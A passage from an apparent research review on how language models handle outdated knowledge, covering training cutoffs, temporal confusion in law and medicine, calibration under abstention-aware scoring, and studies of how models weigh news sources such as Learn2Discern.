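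They also averaged the change that a date makes to the hidden state and added this average to the hidden state of the undated question. This edit recovered the newer name in 29% to 62% of conflicts, while a random change of the same size recovered it in 18% to 31%. Most of the evidence that the direction of the change matters comes from the Qwen models. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 62% and 18%, but for Mistral they were 29% and 24%. The edit also worked at early layers where patching had almost no effect, which agrees with Hase's finding that the place where patching works need not be the best place to intervene.

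All these tests compared two supplied names. When the models wrote freely, they often produced a definition or other text instead of a name, and no method reliably made them write the newer name. This is partly because base models are poor at answering questions, so chat models should be tested separately.

The team's attempt to detect conflicts automatically largely failed. Their probes had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.66 on countries, companies and other bodies left out of the probes' training, and in practice they caught between 3% and 23% of the conflicts. Elbadry's drift probes reached 0.80 to 0.93, but on a different task. A drift probe has to separate facts that have changed since the cutoff from facts that haven't, so it can use general patterns, such as coaches being replaced more often than company owners. Those patterns help little with Hossain's dataset, where every fact had changed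 and the probes had to find the few cases in which the model could produce the newer name but favored the older one.

The settings differed too. Hossain and colleagues took readings from base models at the end of an undated question, before any answer, and had between 123 and 399 conflicts per model to train a probe on. More data might improve the result. But Elbadry's scores suggest that a drift probe wouldn't solve the problem. On every model, it gave negative scores on average to anachronisms, cases where the model named an earlier holder although the fact hadn't changed since the cutoff. If a model trained on text up to the end of 2025 answered "Adams", the drift probe probably wouldn't flag the error, because the model's training text already included the right answer.

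### The order in which a model learned things

A model might still prefer newer facts if it could tell which ones it learned most recently. Probes in Krasheninnikov's experiment with source tags had usually failed to detect which source introduced a person, but *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) had more success detecting the order in which a model learned facts.

Researchers finetuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from 2024, in six stages. Each stage taught it about a different group of famous people whose names were replaced with random aliases, with 16,000 people in all. The researchers then asked the model new questions about the aliases and averaged its hidden states for each group. The six averages lay in training order along one direction. A probe distinguished people in the first stage from those in the last with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would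 give 50%, even for people the probe had not been trained on. The effect also appeared in small Qwen2.5 models and, with a lighter form of finetuning, in Llama-3.1-8B.

The direction mainly tracked the latest exposure. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated an earlier training stage at the end, that stage's group moved to the most recent position. More training on a group also moved that group in the "recent" direction. Thirty further passes through all the data in mixed order weakened the signal, but the probe was still about 63% accurate. The signal also remained after the researchers matched the early and late groups on the size of their hidden states, or on the model's confidence. They don't yet know what produces it.

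When finetuned to report which of two training stages an alias came from, the model answered correctly for 80% of the aliases left out of that finetuning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they can't claim that models use this signal when they answer ordinary questions.

The order in which a model learns facts also need not match the order in which the texts were written. Pretraining usually mixes documents from all years, so a 2022 page about Adams may come after a 2026 page about Cole. If repetition has the same effect in pretraining as in this experiment, a widely copied old fact could look recent. The signal would indicate age only if developers trained on documents in date order.

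One of their tests is closer to the Harrow case, where old and new facts concern the same company. They included every person in both training stages, but with different questions in each, and used a probe to detect which stage had contained a particular question. The probe was only about 60% accurate, and the signal disappeared after mixed training. The model kept a trace of when it had last learned about a person, but hardly any trace of when it had learned a particular fact about them.

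### Two versions of the current year

A model could favour current facts even if they were stored without dates, provided it consistently represented the current year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this both by asking the model for the year and by testing its use of verb tense. For the tense test, they gave the model prompts such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2040 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb ("was", "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The first year for which the present and future forms were more probable is the current year implied by the model's use of tense.

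In 13 base models, including Llama 3.1 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, this implied year was within about ten months of the training cutoff on average. The Wikipedia-matching method from *Dated Data* was off by 2.7 years, but it was designed to date the Wikipedia text a model had learned, not the newest text of any kind. For base models at least, the tense method is a useful alternative to asking a model for its cutoff.

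The implied year and the stated year come from different stages of training. The implied year appeared in pretraining and depended on the pretraining text. In OLMo 2, it moved from 2021 or 2022 to 2023 or 2024 when the developers switched to a second set of pretraining documents. The year the model gave when asked was unstable during pretraining, averaging between 2011 and 2016, and settled on 2023 only after finetuning on example conversations. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every year in those conversations, a small OLMo 2 model gave the year as 2223.

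The mechanisms for tense and for the stated year also differ. In OLMo 2 7B, the researchers found a single direction in the hidden state of the year token that affected tense. Swapping the value along that direction between a past and a future year usually switched the verb's tense. This resembles factual recall, with the year as the subject and the tense as its attribute. They found no such consistent route for the stated year. When they disabled parts of the network, the parts that affected the answer changed with the wording of the question.

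Many chatbots receive the date in a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with 351 different years between 1900 and 2250. A 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model that they had finetuned to expect such a prompt stated the given year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tense matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Other models, including Google's Gemma 3 (2025) and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (2026), gave more mixed results:

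| Model | Stated the given year | Verb tense matched the given year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

In most of these models, a prompt therefore changes the stated year far more easily than the tense, but it can change the tense too. The largest Qwen model adjusted its tense for about half the years, and in Gemma 3 4B the prompt changed the tense more often than the stated year. Most of the target years were decades or centuries away from the present, which is a harder test than telling a model trained on data up to 2024 that it is now 2026.

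Verb tense is only an indirect guide to how a model handles facts. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried to infer the current year from factual questions, but got no clear result. A chatbot that correctly states the date from its system prompt could still name Adams when asked who runs Harrow. Hossain's results suggest that a date next to the question can help, but Hossain didn't test a date in a system prompt.

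Finally, the researchers tried to change each year by editing the weights of a small OLMo 2 model. Each edit changed the year it targeted and left the other almost untouched. When they set the implied year to 1988, the model favoured the present or future tense for any year from 1988 onwards, but it still answered 2023 when asked what year it was.

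## Tests of memory alone: outdated answers and misplaced confidence

To measure how often a model's answers are out of date, researchers ask it questions with search switched off, so that it can only use knowledge stored in its parameters. The results vary a good deal by subject, because share prices, medical guidelines and laws go out of date in different ways.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

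Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on the newest models with *FinCutBench*, a set of 9,000 multiple-choice questions about finance, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Each question concerns a fact that became public in that month, such as an interest-rate decision, and has four options, so guessing would get 25% right. They fitted a line to each model's monthly scores that starts level, slopes down and then levels off again. The month in which it levels off is the model's measured boundary.

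| Model | Released | Cutoff stated by the developer | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

The boundary marks the end of a decline that can begin much earlier. Claude Haiku 5.5's scores started to fall in October 2025, eight months before its boundary. Its boundary also varied by topic, from March 2026 for market movements to August 2026 for economic statistics and policy. Claude Haiku 4.5's boundary is the least certain, because repeating the analysis on resampled questions gave dates from July 2024 to April 2025.

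Both GPT models answered some questions about events after their stated cutoffs. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) suggests this can happen when the developer's date covers only the pretraining text and material collected later, such as users' ratings of answers, adds a little newer information.

Li and colleagues also asked models to recall companies' quarterly earnings per share. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were close enough for 87% of the results published before its decline began, but for only 31% of those published after its boundary. An older Qwen model's score on the same questions fell by about 9 points, so the later questions were only slightly harder.

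*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found a similarly abrupt change in forecasting accuracy at each model's own cutoff. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. On questions from before their cutoffs, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from 2025, averaged about 0.11, despite instructions to ignore what they knew of the outcome. On later questions they averaged 0.24. Human forecasters scored 0.23 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, so the two sets were about equally hard.

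*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* found a different pattern for clinical guidelines, a steady decline, possibly because nobody can know a share price in advance, whereas a new guideline usually rests on trials that doctors have discussed for years. A model could therefore pick the new recommendation without having read the guideline, which would make the drop at the cutoff smaller. Scores before the cutoff would also be lower if the training data contained little about recent changes. The test set, TempoMed-Bench, has only 721 questions spread over nearly two decades, too few to locate a drop precisely within a particular year.

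A model's effective cutoff can also come well before the stated one. Cheng and colleagues traced this to old web pages and undetected near-copies. In RedPajama's training data, over 80% of the copies they found of the tested Wikipedia articles dated from before 2023, even though the data included a full Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Removing duplicates could also make the effective cutoff earlier, as it did in a version of Pythia trained without the standard version's extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia.

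The mismatch persists in newer models. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the same method to five Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models with cutoffs in December 2023. The models best matched Wikipedia as it stood between September 2018 and November 2020.

These dates don't contradict the ones in the table, because FinCutBench measures roughly the last month from which a model has retained much, while the table's dates show which version of an article it has retained best. A model's training data could have included news of Cole's appointment at Harrow even if the model retained the page naming Adams far better.

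Some models show both effects. *LLMLagBench* scored answers to 1,713 questions about news events on a scale from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Its stated cutoff of January 2025 is close to the second drop but does not reflect the first. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model from 2025, the only drop came in September 2023, most of a year before its stated cutoff. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021.

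### Questions about the past

People sometimes need to know an earlier rule, not just the current one. A doctor reviewing an old case needs to know which guidelines applied at the time, and a court often has to apply the law in force when the events took place.

Each question in TempoMed-Bench has five options: the current recommendation, an outdated one, two wrong ones and "I don't know". The benchmark tests historical knowledge by changing the year in the question to that of the older guideline, which makes the outdated option correct. Models' accuracy on these historical questions was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidance. In one comparison, GPT-5, from 2025, answered 79.7% of the current questions correctly and 37.7% of the historical ones.

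For each year from 2000 to 2026, the team then asked five models whether they agreed with the old recommendation and with the new one, according to the latest guideline at that time. A model that knew the history would switch from the old to the new recommendation once, in the right year. GPT-5 did this for only 3.6% of the guideline pairs, and for 78% its answers followed no regular pattern, changing back and forth between neighbouring years. The percentages suggest there were about 55 pairs, so 3.6% would be two. The standard was also strict, because one stray answer among the 54 for each pair could break the pattern. But steadier answers weren't always better, since MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, agreed with both recommendations in every year for over half the pairs.

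Models make a similar mistake in law. China's Civil Code replaced a set of older statutes in 2021, but the old law still governs many disputes about earlier events. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, gave nine models the facts of cases decided between 2022 and 2024 and asked which provisions applied. The score was the number of provisions that both the model and the court cited, in the same version, divided by the number that either cited. All nine models scored above 0.70 when the new law applied and below 0.25 when the old law did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors were citations of the Civil Code in place of an older statute.

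Yet the models had learned much of the relevant law. Huang and colleagues showed them provisions and asked which version of the law each came from, and the models answered correctly 88% to 100% of the time. They also correctly answered over 80% of abstract questions about which law applies when. Adding a hint to the prompt about how laws apply over time raised scores on old-law cases from 0.237 to 0.416 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.014 to 0.113 for Claude Opus 4.6, both 2026 models. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.4, but the smallest Qwen3 model tested fell from 0.292 to 0.020 when it reasoned before answering.

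In *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), language models answering questions about German law applied both outdated rules and rules that were not yet in force at the time of the events. In one question, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful, but a rule that took effect that August would have allowed it. On questions like this, strong models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, frequently applied the newer rule. In another question, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction in February 2025. The objection is valid only because the law had changed on 1 January. Models whose training ended before such changes did much worse on questions like this.

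Sometimes a model seems to ignore the year. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) report that Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, correctly named Nawaz Sharif as Pakistan's prime minister in 1992 but gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010. When they removed the year from questions about old news, GPT-4, also from 2023, still gave the expected answer to about half the questions it had got right with the year included. A correct answer to a dated question therefore doesn't prove that the model used the date. When they replaced the year with a phrase such as "5 years ago", GPT-4 gave about 30% fewer correct answers, although all the models could work out which year the phrase meant.

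In Hossain's office-holder tests, models favoured the older name in many cases, whereas in medicine and law they tend to favour the newer rule. The amount of text about each version probably explains both results. People had been writing about the Civil Code for years before these models were trained, and some of TempoMed-Bench's "current" guidelines date from as early as 2008. People have had less time to write about a newly appointed chief executive than about a predecessor who ran the company for a decade. This explanation is an inference from the test designs, and testing it would require counting how often each version appears in the training text.

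### Retractions, overruled cases and deprecated functions

A retraction changes an article's standing but leaves its findings in circulation in the same words. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) chose 161 articles that journals had retracted before October 2023 and that had attracted a lot of attention on social media. Thelwall gave three open models each title and abstract and asked whether the journal had retracted the article. GPT-OSS-120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek-R1 70B recognised 19 (12%).

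All three models recognised the same 14 articles. Independent guesses at those rates would have produced less than one such match on average, so these weren't lucky guesses. But the models often gave a wrong explanation for a correct verdict. Gemma, for example, attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data and results that others could not reproduce. According to the journal's notice, the paper had misdescribed the origin of its materials, its measurements and its data processing.

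False alarms were rare. Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 articles from eight journals, and the models wrongly reported a retraction 28 times when given the title and abstract and 55 times when given the full text. Those 55 errors were 0.11% of the usable answers, but nearly half the replies to the full texts were unusable. The low rates are also weak evidence of what the models had learned, because retractions are so rare that "no" is the best guess even without any information about an article.

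The wording of the question may also have kept the models from using information learned in training. Many of the "no" answers cited the lack of any sign of retraction in the title or abstract, as though the task were to search the supplied text. The models usually found such a sign when there was one. The comparison set accidentally included three retracted articles whose titles began with "RETRACTED:", and the models, given the full texts, identified them in eight of nine attempts. Thelwall tested open models from 2025, without search, and the larger commercial models of 2026 may do better.

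Courts similarly change a decision's standing when they overrule it. The closest test of models' memory in this area is *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), which asked four models about randomly chosen US federal cases, with questions ranging from whether a case existed to how it related to another precedent. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The models did better on newer and better-known cases. These models are now obsolete, and because the figures cover every kind of question, they don't show how often a model treats an overruled decision as good law.

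Programming offers a cleaner comparison. A deprecated function still works, but its developers advise against using it, usually because they have provided a replacement. The PyTorch library replaced *torch.gels* with *torch.lstsq* in 2019, then replaced that with *torch.linalg.lstsq* in 2021. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 such replacements from eight Python libraries. They cut real programs off just before the line that called the old or new function and had seven models, including GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, continue the code.

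All seven models suggested deprecated functions. How often they did so depended strongly on whether the code before the cut came from a program that used the old function or the new one. The surrounding code seems to imply a date, just as a mention of Harrow's new factory makes Cole's name more likely. Wang and colleagues then replaced each deprecated name with the current one and had the model rewrite the rest of the call. This repaired over 85% of cases in the open models, but it requires a list of replacements, which most kinds of facts don't have.

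### Answer keys that go out of date

A test can itself be outdated. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India loses a mark. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for such cases in five popular tests released between 2017 and 2023. They selected the questions whose answers can change and searched the web for the answers as of July 2025. The official answer no longer matched the current one for 24% to 64% of these questions, depending on the test, and for 37% in TruthfulQA.

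They then tested eight small models from 2023 and 2024. On questions whose answers can change, between 8% and 24% of a model's answers agreed with the new facts but counted as wrong. The effect on a model's total score is smaller because that score also includes questions whose answers don't change.

The search results also contain errors. In a sample checked by hand, about one in ten of the "current" answers was wrong. BoolQ, where every answer is yes or no, has the highest share of outdated answers, at 64%, which seems too high for time alone to explain. GPT-4o-mini lost marks for giving current answers more often than any other model on four of the five tests, but it had also extracted many of the current answers from the search results, which may have made its own answers more likely to match them. Although the size of the problem is uncertain, models clearly lose more marks for learning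 newer facts as a fixed answer key ages.

### Calibration and the passage of time

An outdated answer does less harm if the model presents it as doubtful. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence p,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. The confidence can be the probability the model assigns to its answer or a figure that it states in words.

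In an encouraging early study from 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion weights, mostly on exam and trivia questions. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and they could estimate whether their own proposed answers were true. The team also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. This ability carried over only partly to new kinds of questions.

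Next-word prediction should produce good calibration of this kind. If 60% of the sentences about Harrow name Adams, a model that gives "Adams" a probability of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of those sentences. But the probability that Adams runs the company today may not be 60%.

A model's calibration can worsen simply because time passes. Suppose a model names the holders of 100 posts, each with 90% confidence, and 90 of the names are right at its training cutoff. Over the next few years, 30 of the posts change hands, affecting right and wrong answers in equal proportion. Of the 90 right answers, 27 become outdated and 63 remain right. The model's weights haven't changed, so it is still 90% confident in each answer. Its Brier score has risen from 0.09 to 0.306, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get with 50% confidence in every answer.

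Lowering the model's confidence to 63% on every answer would restore its calibration, but wouldn't separate safe answers from doubtful ones. For that, its confidence would have to reflect how often each kind of post changes hands. Suppose 50 of the posts were held by football coaches, 28 of whom were replaced, and 50 by company owners, only 2 of whom were. About 20 of the model's answers about coaches and 43 of its answers about owners would then still be right.

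| Confidence in each name | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every post | No | 0.306 |
| 63% for every post | Yes | 0.233 |
| 40% for coaches, 86% for owners | Yes | 0.178 |

With the last set of figures, if the model answered only when it was more than 50% confident, it would name the owners and decline to name the coaches. This would cut its wrong answers from 37 to 7, but it would also give about 20 fewer right answers about coaches.

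### When models say they don't know

Common ways of scoring models discourage this kind of caution. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can then only help, however unsure the model is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on a set of short factual questions. By accuracy alone, the older o4-mini looks slightly better, with 24% right against 22% for a small GPT-5 model. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and declined to answer 1%, while the GPT-5 model was wrong on 26% and declined to answer 52%.

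Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that has probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 90% sure of a coach's name expects to gain 0.6 points and answers. But if so many coaches have since changed that the true chance is only 40%, its expected score is −1.4. The penalty therefore rewards honesty about uncertainty the model already has, but doesn't make it aware that time has passed.

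TempoMed-Bench, from 2026, shows the same scoring problem in medicine. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had the lowest accuracy of the 14 models in the main comparison (45%), but it also chose a wrong recommendation least often. It chose "I don't know" for 37% of the questions, while GPT-5 did so for 2.5% and GPT-4.1 never did. When GPT-4o did choose a recommendation, it chose the outdated one 14% of the time, only slightly less often than GPT-5 (17%) and GPT-4.1 (19%).

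Models do better when a question makes their ignorance obvious. *LLMLagBench* told models to write "I don't know" when they didn't know an answer. On events after the last drop in their scores, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the time and GPT-4o 99% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of the time, and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%. One question asks who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. The date is recent, and a model with an earlier cutoff has never read about the event. "Who runs Harrow?" includes no date or unfamiliar event, and the model has already learned a name it can give as the answer.

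Models also differ in how readily they abstain when the evidence is in the context. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave models 236 US Supreme Court opinions that had overruled earlier cases and asked whether each had overruled the case in question. The right answer was always yes. GPT-5 said yes 178 times, no 55 times and "unknown" 3 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes 100 times, no 5 times and "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 would rank higher on accuracy, but a lawyer who could check the unknown cases might prefer Gemini's answers.

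### Predicting which facts will change

A model could allow for the passage of time if it could estimate how long each fact is likely to stay true. In 2023 Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi trained models to predict this. They used the predictions to avoid giving answers that had probably expired and to decide which answers to check against newer sources, which improved calibration. In 2024 Constanza Fierro and colleagues found that the confidence and hidden states of six language models differed between facts that change and facts that don't. Like the later drift probe, this suggests that models pick up some information about which facts can change.

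The model makes this adjustment by multiplying its confidence at the cutoff by the chance that the fact hasn't changed since. For the company in the earlier example, which had changed its chief executive twice in ten years, that chance is 0.67 after two years, so a confidence of 0.9 falls to 0.60. A confidence of 0.9 in someone's birthplace stays the same, because a birthplace doesn't change.

To use this rule, a model needs today's date and its own cutoff, and it may be wrong about both. Grok-4, a 2025 model, gave its cutoff as November 2023, but *LLMLagBench* placed it in late 2024. If the model in the example calculated with three years instead of the correct two, its confidence would fall to 0.49, and it would decline to answer under a 50% threshold even though the name would still be more likely right than wrong.

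With good calibration, a system can warn a user that a name may be out of date or look it up, but a model whose training ended before Cole took over still can't supply Cole's name from memory. Allowing for change over time also doesn't help with a claim that was never true. If enough sites repeat the ferry story as fact, a model may be confident in it, and predicting how often capitals move would give it no reason to doubt the story. A developer also needs correct, current answers to measure calibration. If the answer key still names Adams, adjusting the model's confidence to fit the key will make the model more confident in that outdated answer.

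## Tests with the source shown: how models weigh who said it

When a claim appears in the context with its source attached, a model can use what it has learned about that source. A user might tell it that a business newspaper, a stranger on a forum or a friend says that Cole now runs Harrow. These reports deserve different weights, and probability theory gives a way to calculate them.

### How much a source should count

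Bayes' rule works with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a source is right a fraction r of the time, both when such claims are true and when they are false. Its support for a yes-or-no claim should then change the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × r / (1 − r)

If a model gives a 20% probability to the claim that Cole runs Harrow, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Support from a newspaper that is right 95% of the time multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The new odds are 4.75, or a probability of 83%.

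| How often the source is right | Odds multiplied by | 20% should become |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 83% |
| 75% | 3 | 43% |
| 55% | 1.22 | 23% |
| 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1% |

A source that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so its support should not change how likely a claim seems. Support from a source that is nearly always wrong counts against the claim.

A second source adds to the evidence only if it reached its conclusion separately. If two sources are each right 75% of the time and checked the claim independently, each multiplies the odds by 3, and together they raise the probability that the claim is true from 20% to 69%. If the second source copied the first, the probability should stay at 43%, the same as with one source. The hundreds of sites that copied the ferry story should therefore count as one source.

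Hardly anyone knows how often a given website is right about a given subject, so most experiments test only whether models give more weight to better sources.

### Learn2Discern

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, Learn2Discern, which ran almost 670,000 trials on 13 models. The researchers first asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as Haiti's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. They then told it that a named news site "said the answer is" some figure and asked, "What do you think now?" The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3.

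The 132 news sites varied in popularity and reliability. Their reliability scores came from earlier research that combined several sets of expert ratings, which broadly agreed. Because the researchers paired sites with figures regardless of reliability, they could measure a model's response to the source separately from its response to the claim.

The main measure, source discernment, is the rank correlation between a site's reliability and how much it changes the model's answer. It would be 1 if more reliable sites always produced larger changes, and 0 if reliability made no difference. The 13 models scored between 0.02 and 0.06. A site's popularity mattered about twice as much as its reliability, with overall correlations of 0.07 and 0.03, but both effects were tiny.

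This correlation mixes questions whose answers have very different scales, from small counts to national statistics, which would lower the score even for a model that weighed sources well. A second measure avoids this by comparing two sites on the same question with the same multiplier. The more reliable site produced the larger change 51% or 52% of the time in every model, compared with 50% by chance. Ties count as half, and some don't show a failure to weigh sources, since a model that knows the answer should ignore a wrong figure from any site. But even if half the comparisons were ties, a score of 52% would mean that the more reliable site produced the larger change in only 54% of the rest.

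Truth discernment measures whether a model changes its answer more when the new figure would bring it closer to the truth. The improvement on offer is

I = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

If the truth is 60 and the model first says 90, a claim of 60 would improve the answer by 30, while a claim of 180 would make it worse by 90. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between this improvement (I), which is negative when a claim makes the answer worse, and how much the model changes its answer. A model that accepts every claim can score below zero, because the claims furthest from the truth then change its answer the most. That may be why Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which often gave up correct answers, scored lowest.

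| Model | Released | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer when given a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

Newer models were generally better at judging whether claims were true, but not at judging sources. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, truth discernment nearly tripled while source discernment fell by almost half. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model judge whether a figure is plausible, but judging a news site requires facts about the site that training may not supply. GPT-5 was the newest model they tested, so the result may not hold for models from late 2026.

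A model could fail to weigh sources well because it misjudges them or because it doesn't apply its own judgement. To separate the two, the researchers had models rate each site's reliability before answering again. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the actual scores, so the models had a fair but imperfect idea of which sites were reliable. How much they changed their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with the actual scores. So the models misjudged many sites and also followed their own ratings only loosely, even though the prompt told them to change their answers more for reliable sources.

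A model might also have good reason to disregard the named site, because the person reporting what the site said could be mistaken or lying. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini two other versions of the prompt. One told the model that it had searched the web and verified the site's figure, and the other presented the figure as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.00 and 0.04. With 2,000 trials per version, the researchers could have missed a gain of a few hundredths, but not a large one.

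### Strong preferences between sources

Other experiments have found that models respond strongly to a source's name. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models, mostly small ones from 2024 and 2025, pairs of texts with the same meaning but different source labels. The models had to pick, for example, the news story with higher journalistic standards or the better research paper. The larger models strongly preferred some sources over others, and their preferences were largely the same.

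Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 news events, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles, the models' choices shifted with the names. An article with a right-leaning perspective did better under a left-leaning outlet's name, so the name could outweigh the content.

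Some of these preferences make sense. Models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about health, but only 19% of the time when it was about computer vision. Others are hard to justify. Some models favoured accounts with more followers, and others those with fewer. Models also responded differently to a source's age depending on whether the label gave its founding year or the number of years since. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name but only 53% of the time under its handle on X, apparently because it didn't recognise them as the same source.

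Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the facts and the sources in *Whose Facts Win?* so that familiar names would not affect the results. They gave 13 open models from 2024 and 2025 two tables about a fictional person, place or organisation. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. They recorded the probability that a model gave each answer, first without sources and then with one source attached to each table. If adding the sources raised the probability of the first table's answer from 50% to 60%, that table's source had an advantage of 10 percentage points.

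On average, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both agencies and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users. All 13 favoured newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. Nothing in the tables could settle the disagreement, but most models rarely used the option to say that the question couldn't be answered.

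These preferences persist in newer models and in live web searches. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 2026, search for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers compared results from different websites that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position on the page. Every model favoured some sites over others. All 12 favoured Walmart and ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

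A model could select a worse result over a better one if the worse one came from a site it preferred. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer than the other and the model selected only one of them. In the median case, the model selected the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site. This fell to 2% when the sites were reversed, and was 19% when the model neither favoured nor avoided either site. The researchers also swapped the site names on pairs of equally suitable results, and the same product or paper did better under a preferred site's name.

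Choosing a shop differs from judging a factual claim, because a shopper may care about delivery or returns as well as the listed details. But the experiment also suggests that models learn source preferences from each source's record in the training data, as in the earlier experiment with random source tags. Song and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products labelled with invented shop names. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose it 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. When it had the better product in only 20%, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time.

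### How a model can have preferences without tracking reliability

These strong preferences are consistent with the near-chance scores on Learn2Discern, because a model can favour some sources without favouring the reliable ones. Suppose a model changes its answer by 10 points for either of two famous news sites and by 2 points for either of two obscure ones. If one famous site and one obscure site are reliable, the average change is 6 points for both the reliable and the unreliable pair, so the model's source discernment is zero despite its strong preference for famous sites.

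Learn2Discern's sample has 22 sites for each combination of high or low reliability and high, medium or low popularity, so popularity doesn't predict reliability within it. A preference for famous sites might work better on the open web, if famous sites tend to be more reliable there. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to use popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness. A model that did this would give too little weight to a careful local newspaper and too much to a famous but careless site.

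Fame can't be the whole explanation, since popularity also had little effect in Learn2Discern. The tasks also differ. Khan, Schuster and Song compared sources side by side with equally good content, so even a slight preference could decide the choice. Learn2Discern showed the model one source at a time, and the model had to weigh that source's claim against an answer it had already given. All the sources in Learn2Discern were news sites, which differ less from one another than a government registry does from an anonymous account.

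### Ignoring an unreliable text

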